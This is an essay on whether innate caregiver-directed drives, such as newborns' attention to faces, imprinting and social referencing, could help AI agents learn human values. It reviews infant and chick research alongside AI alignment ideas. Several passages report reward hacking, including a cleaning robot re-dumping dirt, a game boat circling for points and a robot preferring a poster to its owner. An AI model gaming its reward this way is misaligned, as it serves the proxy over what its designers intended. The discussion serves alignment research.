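# Caregiver-directed drives as a bootstrap for value learning in artificial agents

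## What a caregiver-directed drive is and what it is meant to do

A caregiver-directed drive is a motivation that a learner has before any learning takes place and that is directed at its caregiver. The caregiver is the person who protects the learner, shows it how things work and responds to what it does. Human infants, for example, have drives to look at faces, stay near familiar adults, copy them and please them. In an artificial agent, the equivalent is a term the designer builds into the training objective in advance, such as a small reward for keeping a person in view. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hope such drives could act as a bootstrap, a simple starting point from which an agent would learn human values that nobody had spelled out.

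A common laboratory scene shows several of these drives at work. A ten-month-old girl is sitting on the floor near her father when an experimenter puts down an unfamiliar toy dog that barks. She stops, looks round at her father's face, sees him smile at the dog, and crawls towards it. Had he looked alarmed, she might well have stayed put or backed away. Psychologists call this social referencing. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) dates its onset to between 7 and 10 months, though researchers still dispute whether the infant is looking for information or for comfort.

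The episode lasts a few seconds. Together with what often follows it, it takes at least six abilities, and a robot would need some counterpart of each:

- finding the person, which means picking the father out from the furniture;
- following his attention, so that his smile counts as a smile about the dog;
- reading the reaction as encouragement or warning;
- copying, if he pats the dog and she then pats it too;
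- seeking approval, when she looks back to see whether he is pleased;
- inferring his aim, for instance when he strains towards the dog and she works out that he wants it.

### Basic terms

Much of the machine work on these abilities uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts itself so as to collect more of a numerical reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers. For a cleaning robot it might give one point for each patch of dirt removed and nothing for anything else. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions; "if there is dirt ahead, vacuum it, otherwise turn left" is a very simple one. In symbols, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected total

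R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent typically starts with a random policy and improves it by trial and error.

*Value learning* means acquiring goals or norms from people instead of being given a complete specification. For example, a household robot has learned a value if it sees every visitor leave their shoes at the door and then starts keeping its muddy wheels off the carpet.

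*Inverse reinforcement learning* is one technique for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal. Suppose a gardener can reach her shed in five steps across a flower bed or in eight steps around it, and always goes around. If each step takes one unit of effort, she must dislike treading on the bed at least as much as three units of effort. The same walk would fit a dislike equal to 300 units of effort, or a gardener who is indifferent to flowers but dislikes mud on her shoes. Usually, many reward functions fit the same observations.

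### Why a small starting kit is attractive

Designers need a bootstrap because they cannot write down a complete reward function for decent behaviour. Even narrow tasks are hard to specify. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes a real case. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for in-game points, assuming that points would track good racing. The boat left the course for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing and drove in circles there.

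Adding rules of conduct to the task reward has limited effect. If breaking a rule loses the agent 10 points, for example, it will tend to keep the rule when the task is worth 5 and break it when the task is worth 50. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) showed in *Alignment by Socialization* that when agents trade a task off against a rule using fixed weights, the probability of choosing the task approaches one as its value grows, even in situations where people never reward that choice. An absolute prohibition avoids this, but only for rules that the designer can state correctly beforehand.

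People may also be unable to supply the list at all. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that people often misjudge their own goals and hold contradictory ones, and that each generation has to revise its norms to suit new circumstances. Parents nonetheless raise children who mostly share their values. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, observe that children can become decent people without being able to state the rules they live by.

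Evolution seems to have relied on a fairly short specification. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out nearly blank, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards. The hardwired part has no concept of a scientist, yet a person who blunders in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed. On this theory, genes supply simple rewards and biases, such as an interest in faces and voices, rather than a list of people whose opinions should matter, and learning builds the rest. The essay acknowledges that the biological details are speculative. The theory appeals to engineers because they might be able to specify a handful of simple terms, whereas they can't specify a full account of human values.

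### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine like a child dates from the start of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily, would need fifty years to write a program equal to an adult mind in conversation. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped the child's brain would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He did not expect the first child program to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. This process would resemble natural selection, but it would be faster and guided by deliberate choices rather than chance.

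Turing thought reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching because they convey too little information. A teacher with no other channel can convey at most one bit per reward or punishment. Twenty yes-or-no signals can single out one possibility among about a million, which is far from enough to convey a poem. So the machine would also need what he called "unemotional" channels, such as a language for receiving orders.

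In Turing's example of an order, the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records as a fact that the teacher said so, combines it with another stored fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and classes the order as well established. Turing stipulates that the machine is built to carry out any order classed this way. The teacher therefore provides the content of the order, but the machine acts on it because the builder made it do so.

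In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) trace a line from Turing to the "model raising" that Aydin and colleagues propose for language models. The proposal would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I" who, for example, learns about kindness from a grandfather, so that the model learns values along with knowledge from the start. In Turing's terms, this changes the education, whereas caregiver-directed drives change the child program. The robotics work in *From Language to Drives* (2026) also changes the child program, using large language and vision models to turn human purposes into drives that guide a robot's learning.

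A good education cannot make up for a child program that lacks the machinery to respond to it. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes considers the suggestion of raising an AI in a loving human family. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with serious injuries as a result, and loving care would not change a rock at all. His own formula, which is somewhat simplified, requires both suitable innate social instincts and suitable life experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, offers an analogy in his written dialogue with Alexander. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold does not contain the instructions for fur. Growing a thick coat in response to cold takes more inherited machinery than growing one regardless of the weather. Likewise, a machine that became kind when treated kindly would need machinery for doing so, which somebody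 would have to design.

### Information, inference and motivation

A drive towards caregivers might supply three different things, and a mechanism that supplies one may do nothing for the other two.

A caregiver-directed drive might give the agent access to information about norms. An agent that watches people and looks where they look will see which objects they handle gently and what makes them wince. An agent with the same cameras but no such bias may mostly record things that have nothing to do with norms.

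A caregiver-directed drive might improve *inference*, the step from what the agent has seen to the right conclusion. The father's frown could be about the dog, the noise or a stain on the carpet, and the gardener's detour could be about flowers or shoes. Watching them for longer will narrow the options only if the agent has sensible assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

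A caregiver-directed drive might instead provide the motivation to act on what the agent learns about a person's wants. Understanding people is not enough, since a confidence trickster reads people accurately and robs them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the related example of a robot that works out from someone's morning routine that they want coffee. If the robot simply adopted this desire, it would want coffee for itself, whereas the designer wants it to help the person get coffee.

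Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a small result about the gap between knowledge and motivation. If a learner's objective is its own reward, and neither the objective nor the inputs depend on what happens to another person, then changing the labels that mark which outcomes harm that person leaves the learner's training exactly the same, because the labels never enter the calculation. The theorem covers only this extreme case. An agent rewarded for human smiles does have an objective that depends on people, but their smiles don't always reflect their welfare.

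Christian cites experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-olds saw an adult with full hands approach a closed door, and went to help without being asked. To do that, a child has to notice the adult, work out the adult's aim and want to see it achieved. These three appear together so often in young children that they are easy to mistake for one ability, but a machine could have any one of them without the others.

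### Two directions of care

The word "care" covers two sets of motivations, those for seeking care and those for giving it. *Neural basis of attachment-caregiving systems interaction* summarises the attachment theory of the psychiatrist John Bowlby, in which infants have an attachment system that makes them cry, cling and move towards a particular adult when they need security. In the same theory, adults have a caregiving system, which evolved in parallel and prompts them to approach and comfort a child they perceive to be in distress. The two systems also mature at different times, and in women the caregiving system remains immature until late adolescence. A computational model of attachment, *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system*, likewise lists seeking care and giving care as separate innate motivations.

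Caregiver-directed drives are the drives an infant has toward its caregiver. The infant wants the caregiver's presence, attention and approval, which is different from wanting the caregiver to flourish. Writing on AI easily mixes the infant's side of this relationship with the adult's. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) finds both in Christian's essay, which compares training an AI to raising a child and also anticipates AI systems that take care of people. Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" concerns the adult's side, though Balogh argues that a machine would have to be a child before it could be a mother.

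### Inherited failures

A mechanism borrowed from human development can have the same faults in a machine as in a person. In the simplest example, which Christian retells, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, and she tipped the dustpan out on the floor so that she could sweep them up again and earn more praise. The vacuum robot's policy is almost exactly the same. People and artificial agents are also both vulnerable to bad influences. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), which recommends teaching AI agents values in stages as they develop, warns that even deeply rooted values may give way under stress or toxic influence, as they can in people. Brennan and colleagues reach a similar view from their model, in which a manipulated environment shapes an agent towards bad conduct as effectively as a good one shapes it towards good conduct.

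Some machine versions leave out a safeguard that the child has. In his draft chapter *Attachments and Goals* (2005), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argues that praise from someone a child is attached to can change what the child wants, but praise from a stranger ordinarily should not, because then any stranger could change the child's goals by praising whatever suited them. He therefore drew the mechanism as an AND gate, which raises a goal's standing only when the child is praised and the praise comes from an attachment figure. He knew of no brain research that had located such a circuit, and he conceded that compliments from strangers have some effect on most people. Still, an engineer who rewards a robot for any approving voice has left out the check on who is speaking.

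Human children are weaker evidence for the approach than they seem. Byrnes notes that if an artificial agent were like humans in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. He expects real systems to differ from humans in body, upbringing and possibly intelligence, and to have only an incomplete copy of human instincts. Anyone relying on such a system would then need to know which instinct, combined with which experience, produces which part of human decency, and nobody has worked that out yet.

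## Newborns' attention to faces, voices and movement

Before a baby can check her father's reaction to a toy dog, she has to find him in the room. A ten-month-old has had plenty of practice at this. Even without any practice, babies turn towards some patterns more than others within minutes of birth, and face-like patterns are among those they turn towards most. An engineer would call this bias a social-attention prior, a built-in tendency to attend to other agents. It is fairly easy to study because a few black marks on a white card can trigger it.

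### Tracking experiments in the first hour of life

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested forty newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They moved a drawing of a face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank past each baby, and the babies turned their eyes and heads most to follow the unscrambled face. The delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks, so the babies had seen very little of anyone's face. Psychologists largely ignored the result for more than a decade. In the usual tests, one-month-olds showed no preference for faces, and it was hard to see why babies would be born with a preference, lose it and regain it at two months.

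Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the experiment with 24 babies in their first hour of life. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. She held a head-shaped card about 20 centimetres from the baby's face and moved it sideways at roughly 5 degrees per second, without knowing which pattern was on the front. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank head for 21. Adding features to the blank head therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face increased it by another 8.

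The team then tested 41 more newborns at a different hospital, adding a card with three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be. The babies' eyes followed the detailed face further than the same three squares upside down, and further than a face with its features in the wrong places. Their eyes followed the upright squares almost as far as the detailed face, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). But they did not follow the upright squares clearly further than the upside-down ones, and head turns showed no differences. Newborns do prefer faces, but these experiments leave it unclear which features of a face produce the preference.

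### CONSPEC and CONLEARN

The puzzle about one-month-olds led to the best-known theory in the field. Older babies took two tests. In a looking test, the baby saw one picture at a time until she looked away. Five-week-olds looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. In a turning test, a motor slowly rotated the baby's chair away from the picture, so she had to keep turning her head to see it. Five-week-olds followed the face furthest, while ten-week-olds showed no preference. A single mechanism could not easily explain why one preference appeared with age as the other disappeared, so Morton and Johnson (1991) concluded in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* that there are two mechanisms.

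CONSPEC, named after conspecifics, or members of the same species, is a detector that holds information about how the parts of a face are arranged. It works without the animal having seen a face before. CONLEARN, which Morton and Johnson spelled CONLERN, is whatever system learns what members of the species actually look like. In human infants the two would work together as follows:

1. Something face-like appears at the edge of the baby's vision.
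2. CONSPEC turns the baby towards it, probably through the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex that helps direct the eyes.
3. In an ordinary home the thing is usually a real face, so CONLEARN receives a view of a real face.
4. With many repetitions CONLEARN builds a representation good enough to pick out faces by itself, and later to tell people apart.
5. In the second or third month the cortex takes control of looking and suppresses the older reflex.

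Morton and Johnson thought CONSPEC "need only be sufficient to select the parent's face" from the things commonly around the infant, so it did not have to be accurate. They thought even two circles side by side might be enough.

Morton and Johnson considered several ways CONSPEC and CONLEARN could be connected. CONSPEC might send CONLEARN a signal to start learning, or might filter what reaches it. In the simplest version, which they preferred for humans, the two have no internal connection. CONSPEC directs the infant's eyes toward faces, and a general-purpose visual learner becomes good at faces because it sees so many of them. This version would also be easy to build, since an engineer would only have to give an ordinary learning system a rule for pointing its camera at faces.

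The rule gives infants a lot of data. *Face Processing in Early Development* (Carnevali, Gui and colleagues, 2022) reviews 129 behavioural studies, including some that put cameras on infants' heads. Three-month-olds had faces in front of them for about 21% of the day, most often the face of their main caregiver. Babies also learn quickly from what they see. At 45 hours old, they preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after about four hours with her in total (Reynolds and Roth, 2018, *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*). What CONLEARN learns depends on who is around the infant. Young infants usually prefer women's faces to men's, but those raised mainly by men prefer men's.

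### Voices and movement

A fetus can hear its mother's voice, so babies start learning from sound before they start learning from sight. Newborns prefer their mother's language to a foreign one, and her voice may also help them learn her face. In a series of studies that Reynolds and Roth describe, newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her speak since birth. A familiar cue may therefore help a baby pick out which new sights to learn.

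Movement also attracts newborns' attention. If an experimenter fixes small lights to an animal's joints and films it in the dark, adults can recognize a walking animal from the moving dots alone. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, report that human newborns and inexperienced chicks both prefer such displays to dots that rotate rigidly. Both also prefer objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only when something hits them. Versace and Vallortigara suggest that social species may share an unlearned system that detects living things from faces, movement and possibly certain sounds.

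### The same pictures for babies and chicks

Even a baby an hour old has seen something, so tests on newborns can't rule out fast learning, and raising a baby in the dark would be unethical. Researchers can raise chicks in the dark, because their visual system develops normally without light. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) therefore ran closely matched experiments on babies and chicks, reported in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. Each test paired a colour photograph of a woman's face with a scrambled image that had the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

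Thirteen newborns, one to five days old, saw five such pairs on a screen. They directed 61% of their glances and 78% of their looking time at the face. The forty chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone, and the experimenters covered their heads when handling them, so none had seen a face of any species. On its second day, each chick spent six minutes in a 45-centimetre runway with a face at one end and its scrambled version at the other. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first and eleven to the scrambled image. Of the time they spent at either end, 71% was near the face.

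The chicks' results make it less likely that human newborns learn their preference in their first hour or day. They also show that the detector is not specific to the chicks' own species, since the chicks approached a photograph of a human. However, the experiment did not compare the face with another object that had most of its detail at the top, and that comparison is central to the main dispute about CONSPEC.

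### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Some psychologists think newborns have no face detector, only immature vision that makes certain patterns easier to see. An early version of this idea was that babies look at whatever has the most contrast at the coarse scale they can resolve. Kleiner tested it in 1987 with 48 newborns. Any picture can be broken down into stripes of different widths, with an amplitude spectrum that records how strong each width is and a phase spectrum that records where the stripes fall. Kleiner combined the amplitude spectrum of a face with the phase spectrum of a lattice. The resulting image should have been as visible to newborns as a face, but it did not look like one. When it was shown beside a face, the babies looked at the face 69% of the time. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for CONSPEC, although Kleiner did not. Visibility clearly matters too, since a checkerboard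 designed to suit newborn eyes drew a far stronger response than Morton and Johnson's schematic face. *Face Perception During Early Infancy*, which used a single standard method at several ages, likewise found that newborns' preferences depended both on how visible a pattern was and on how much it resembled a face.

Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, defend a newer version of the idea. They argue that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half (top-heaviness) and patterns with more elements where the outline is wider. Faces have both properties, but so do many other things. The top-heavy bias probably arises because newborns see better in the upper part of their visual field. In the experiments they cite, newborns preferred three blobs placed at random in the upper half of a head shape to a face-like arrangement. Newborns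 also preferred a scrambled face with extra elements at the top to a real face. A detector for faces should not produce either result. By three months, infants preferred the real face.

A model tested on a humanoid robot further supports this side. The robot favours whatever produces matching signals in its two cameras. Two eyes on a face do this well because they are about as far apart as the viewer's own. The robot reproduced several newborn preferences without a stored template of a face. Reynolds and Roth consider it the strongest model available, but note that it does not reproduce newborns' preference for upright over upside-down faces.

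Three kinds of evidence could help to separate the accounts, and one comes from showing newborns faces with black and white reversed. A face in negative is still top-heavy, but its eyes and mouth are lighter than the skin around them instead of darker. Newborns show no preference for upright faces in negative, as CONSPEC would predict. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that newborns may find negatives harder to make out, in which case the missing preference would be weak evidence for CONSPEC.

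A better comparison is between a face-like pattern and another that is equally top-heavy. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, report that inexperienced chicks choose the face-like one. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, describe their own brain recordings from chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons fired strongly for three features in a face-like arrangement and much less when the arrangement was upside down or asymmetric. They also cite electrical recordings from the scalps of babies one to four days old, which showed a response specific to face-like patterns, not to top-heavy patterns in general.

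The evidence for an innate face detector now looks strong in chicks. It is less settled in human babies, because scalp recordings and looking experiments give conflicting results. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recommend that future studies always include both upside-down and asymmetric versions of the pattern, and use drawings as well as photographs.

Whatever the detector is, it needs faces as input. Kobylkov and Vallortigara discuss an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex and took no interest in faces. The experimenters saw this as evidence against an innate drive to look at faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that normally raised monkeys were attracted to faces before those cortical areas appeared, and suggest that long deprivation may have damaged development. By contrast, Sgadò and colleagues report that Japanese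 macaques still preferred faces after several months without seeing any. When experimenters then let them see only human faces or only monkey faces, their preference shifted towards the kind they saw.

### Inheritance and early change

If genes help to build the drive, they should also contribute to differences between children in how much they look at people. In *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control*, Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of toddlers, mostly 18 to 24 months old, as they watched videos of adults and children. They compared 41 pairs of identical twins with 42 pairs of fraternal twins, and measured similarity with a correlation that is 1 when both twins in every pair score the same and about 0 when they are no more alike than strangers. For time spent looking at eyes, the correlation was 0.91 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal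 twins. For mouths, it was 0.86 and 0.44. Identical twins also tended to start eye movements within about 17 milliseconds of each other. Their looking matched closely even when they watched different videos, which suggests that they shared a habit of seeking out eyes as well as a reaction to particular images.

These toddlers had already spent well over a year looking at people, so the study cannot show what was present at birth. Studies of younger infants find a smaller genetic contribution. *The developing visual system*, a 2025 review, reports that the preference for eyes is 57% heritable at five months. *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* extends the finding to the choice between faces and objects. However, social looking may not be a single trait. Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable genetic influences on eye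 movements*, found separable genetic influences on how infants look at abstract displays and at natural social scenes.

Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that is associated with genetic differences. A drive that every baby had to exactly the same degree would therefore have no measurable heritability, even if it were entirely innate.

Evidence of how the drive can change comes from infants later diagnosed with autism. Jones and Klin, in *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (2013), followed 110 infants, 59 of whom had a sibling with autism, and tested them at ten ages between 2 and 24 months. Their main analysis compared 11 boys later diagnosed with autism with 25 who developed typically. At two months both groups looked at eyes about equally, although Jones and Klin had expected the diagnosed group to look less from the start.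 Over the next four months, eye-looking rose by about 3.6% a month in the typical group and fell by about 4.8% a month in the diagnosed group. By two years the diagnosed boys looked at eyes roughly half as much as the typical group. Boys with steeper declines had greater social difficulties later.

Eleven boys is a small group, but later work supports part of the pattern. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a study in which infants later diagnosed with autism looked less and less at an adult's face during live interaction, and by 12 months looked less than other infants did. When the difference begins is less certain. Sgadò and colleagues cite studies in which newborns with a raised likelihood of autism already responded less to face-like patterns. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (Di Giorgio,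 Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2021) says the difference may be present from birth or may arise at two to three months, when the cortex takes over from older brain structures. Jones and Klin's measurements began at two months, so they cannot show which is correct.

If the decline in looking at eyes does begin when learned attention takes over, an initial bias towards people does not guarantee lasting attention to them, because the transition would be a separate step that can go differently. None of these studies measured whether children who look less at eyes learn different values.

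### Imprinting on the wrong object

Birds show most clearly how a crude detector can lead a newborn to the wrong object in unnatural surroundings. In filial imprinting, newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings approach and follow the first conspicuous object they encounter and form a lasting attachment to it. Versace and Vallortigara note that in nature this object is usually the mother hen. In laboratories, chicks have also become attached to a red box, which experimenters have often used instead.

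Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise many experiments comparing the red box with a stuffed junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen. Inexperienced chicks prefer the stuffed bird, so they have some guidance about what a mother looks like. But a stuffed duck attracts them equally, and so does a stuffed polecat, which preys on chickens. The junglefowl's head mounted on a box attracts them as much as the whole bird, and so does a bird whose parts the experimenters have rearranged. Chicks also show no preference between moving dots that depict a walking hen and dots that depict a walking cat.

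This detector is adequate because the animal standing over a nest of newly hatched chicks is nearly always their mother, so chicks did not need to evolve a way to tell her from a polecat.

The detector can correct some imprinting mistakes. Chicks that have imprinted on a red box shift their preference towards a stuffed hen if they later spend time with one, but chicks that have imprinted on a live hen do not go on to imprint on an artificial object. Early exposure to the right object therefore gives lasting protection. A chick that imprints on the wrong object can recover only if it later encounters a hen that matches the template better than the first object does, so a chick that had imprinted on a polecat would not recover this way.

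### A cheap human detector in a machine

A robot depends on its surroundings in the same way. Suppose its human detector fires on 95% of images that contain a person and 2% of those that do not. In a home where a fifth of the images contain a person, about 92% of the detections are correct. If the robot moves to a warehouse where one image in a hundred contains a person, only about 32% are correct. The detector has not changed, but most of what the robot now treats as people will be coat stands and stacked boxes. Humans make similar errors when they see faces in clouds or the Moon.

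Another problem is that the object that best fits a crude template may not be a real example of what the template is meant to detect. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Kobylkov and Vallortigara use the term for schematic faces, and the top-heavy scrambled pattern that newborns prefer to a real face looks like another case. A baby can do little to obtain more of these patterns, but a robot rewarded for keeping a person in view can search for whatever gives the highest detector score. It may find that a poster on the wall scores higher than its owner and is always available.

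Other people can also exploit the cue deliberately. A photograph, a mask, a face on a screen or any stranger's face would trigger a detector as simple as CONSPEC, which does not distinguish a parent from anyone else. CONLEARN recognises individuals, and becoming attached to one of them requires further mechanisms. A robot that could detect faces but not identify them therefore could not apply Minsky's rule that only praise from an attachment figure should change a child's goals.

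How much damage these errors do depends on what the designer uses the detector for. In Morton and Johnson's preferred version, it only directs the eyes. A baby who stares at a lampshade loses a few seconds, and the reflex fades within a couple of months. If a designer writes the same cue into the reward function, the error becomes part of what the agent is trying to achieve and stays there until someone removes it. It is safer to use the cue early on to collect examples, then rely on a learned model of people that the designer can test. That model may still be wrong if the early examples were, as the chick with the red box shows. Requiring a face, a voice and self-produced movement together would exclude the poster but not a talking robot.

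## Following gaze and reading reactions, in infants and machines

Once the girl has found her father in the room, she still has to work out what he is smiling at. She can do this by following his gaze. Psychologists call it joint attention when two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. Without joint attention, her father's reactions would teach her little about values, because she would know that he disapproved but not what he disapproved of.

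### From following attention to directing it

Infants learn to follow gaze over about a year and a half. Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues (2020) summarise the early steps in *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants*. Very young infants look at a target sooner if an adult has just glanced towards it. Later they distinguish a person who turns with open eyes from one who turns with closed eyes, follow a movement of the eyes alone, and allow for a barrier that blocks the other person's view. *The development of social learning* cites evidence that infants like an object more after following someone's gaze to it, even though that person has shown no reaction to the object.

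Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998), in *Social cognition, joint attention, and communicative competence from 9 to 15 months*, tested the same 24 infants every month between those ages. The infants first shared attention, for example by playing with a toy alongside their mother and looking up at her now and then. Next they followed attention, turning to what an adult was looking at or pointing to. Finally, typically from about 11 or 12 months, they directed attention by pointing themselves, to get an adult to fetch something or just look at it. Their non-social skills did not fit into this sequence. The ages at which the social skills appeared were correlated, so these skills may well have a common basis.

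Directing attention is useful for value learning because it lets the child choose what to learn about. A girl who holds up a snail and looks at her mother will find out what her mother thinks of snails, whereas before she had to wait for her mother to notice one. Mothers can also follow the child's attention. In the same study, infants' earliest gestures and words were related to how much time they spent in joint engagement with their mothers, and to how much their mothers talked about what the infants were already attending to. These are correlations, so they don't show that the mothers' talk affected the infants' communication. Still, someone teaching a robot could similarly talk about the object in front of its camera.

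### Learning from a face that something is dangerous

In social referencing, an infant uses a caregiver's reaction to judge a situation. The most famous experiment used a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface that seems to drop away under part of it. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues set the apparent drop at 30 centimetres, a height at which twelve-month-old crawlers had paused and looked to their mothers in pilot tests. Each mother stood at the far side with a happy or a fearful expression. When the mother looked happy, 14 of 19 infants (74%) crossed. When she looked afraid, none of 17 did. Both groups faced the same drop, so the infants apparently used their mothers' expressions to judge whether it was safe.

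However, infants do not always let a caregiver's frightened expression stop them. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly 75% of the infants never looked to the caregiver for advice, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway.

Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, doubt that the original experiment shows as much as people think. A 30-centimetre drop is too high for most twelve-month-old crawlers, so the infants may have seen it as risky rather than ambiguous. Most did not look at their mothers before crossing. In the fear group, 11 of the 17 infants went over the edge onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass. About 40% of infants dropped out, perhaps because their mothers' frozen expressions upset them.

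Karasik and colleagues therefore used a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch the infant. They first found the highest drop that each of 30 infants could manage. Mothers then encouraged or discouraged the infants in whatever way came naturally, at this borderline height and at higher and lower ones. Experienced 18-month-old walkers took their mothers' advice only at the borderline height. They walked off lower drops and refused to walk off higher ones whatever their mothers said. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers were almost as selective, though they also took advice on somewhat lower drops.

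Twelve-month-olds who had been walking for only about six weeks did much worse. They tried to walk off the 90-centimetre cliff on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers told them not to. On drops 6 centimetres beyond their ability, discouragement made no difference, and they stepped off on 64% of trials. They had noticed the discouragement, since infants in all three groups hesitated almost twice as long when they received it. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the new walkers did not realize that they didn't know what to do. A robot that consults people only when it is unsure would have the same weakness, because it would not ask when it was confident but wrong.

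The wider evidence supports a moderate effect. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies in which infants and toddlers saw a parent react to an unfamiliar toy, stranger or situation. Its meta-analysis found that a parent's fear increased infants' avoidance by 0.46 standard deviations and their signs of fear by 0.39. Results varied widely between studies, and only 11 of the 21 that measured avoidance and 6 of the 17 that measured fear found a clear effect.

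An infant who learns from a parent's fear can also learn fears that are mistaken. Nimphy and colleagues describe a study in which parents with social phobia signalled more threat than other parents when a stranger approached their baby, although there was no danger. Between 10 and 14 months, the babies of mothers with social phobia increasingly avoided being picked up by a stranger. But only three studies tested whether anxious parents' signals affect infants more strongly than other parents' signals do, and none found a stronger effect within a single session.

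Nearly all of this research concerns toys, strangers and heights. An infant learns from a fearful face what may hurt her, which is only a small part of what her parents value. A mother who looks alarmed at a cliff is worried about the baby, but if she looks alarmed when the baby pulls the cat's tail, she may be worried about the cat. The infant could stop in both cases without learning that the cat's welfare matters.

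### Eye contact as the sign of a lesson

Parents teach as well as react, and an infant who could tell when someone was teaching her would know which behaviour to study. According to György Gergely and Gergely Csibra's theory of natural pedagogy, infants can tell from a few simple signals. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three that may be innate: eye contact, taking turns in response to the infant, and infant-directed speech, the sing-song voice adults use with babies. Psychologists call such signals ostensive, meaning that they show someone that a message is intended for them. If a mother catches her baby's eye, says "Look!" in that voice and turns to a cup, the baby should expect to learn something about the cup, and probably about cups in general.

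Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, proposes that infants can detect that someone means to communicate before they know what the message is. The theory does not require them to read minds. This might appeal to an engineer, because a robot could use eye contact as a cue to start a lesson.

The best-known supporting experiment is in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008). Six-month-olds watched videos of a woman who sat between two toys, looked down at the table, and finally turned to one of the toys. In one condition, before turning, she looked into the camera for two seconds with raised eyebrows. In another, she kept looking down while a moving cartoon covered her head to draw the infants' gaze there. Ten infants took part in each condition. Those who had received eye contact tended to look first at the toy she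 turned to, and those who had seen the cartoon did not. The two groups had looked at her head for about the same time (1.61 and 1.54 seconds per trial).

A second experiment kept the cartoon and added a voice saying "Hello". Infants followed the woman's gaze when the speaker used infant-directed speech, but not when the same speaker used the flat tone adults use with each other. Two quite different signals had the same effect, as natural pedagogy predicts.

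In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues suggested that the signals might work just by catching the infant's attention. They showed 22 six-month-olds similar videos, but in one condition the woman shivered while looking down, which catches the eye but isn't a way of addressing anyone. The infants followed her gaze after either a shiver or eye contact, but not when she had done neither. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

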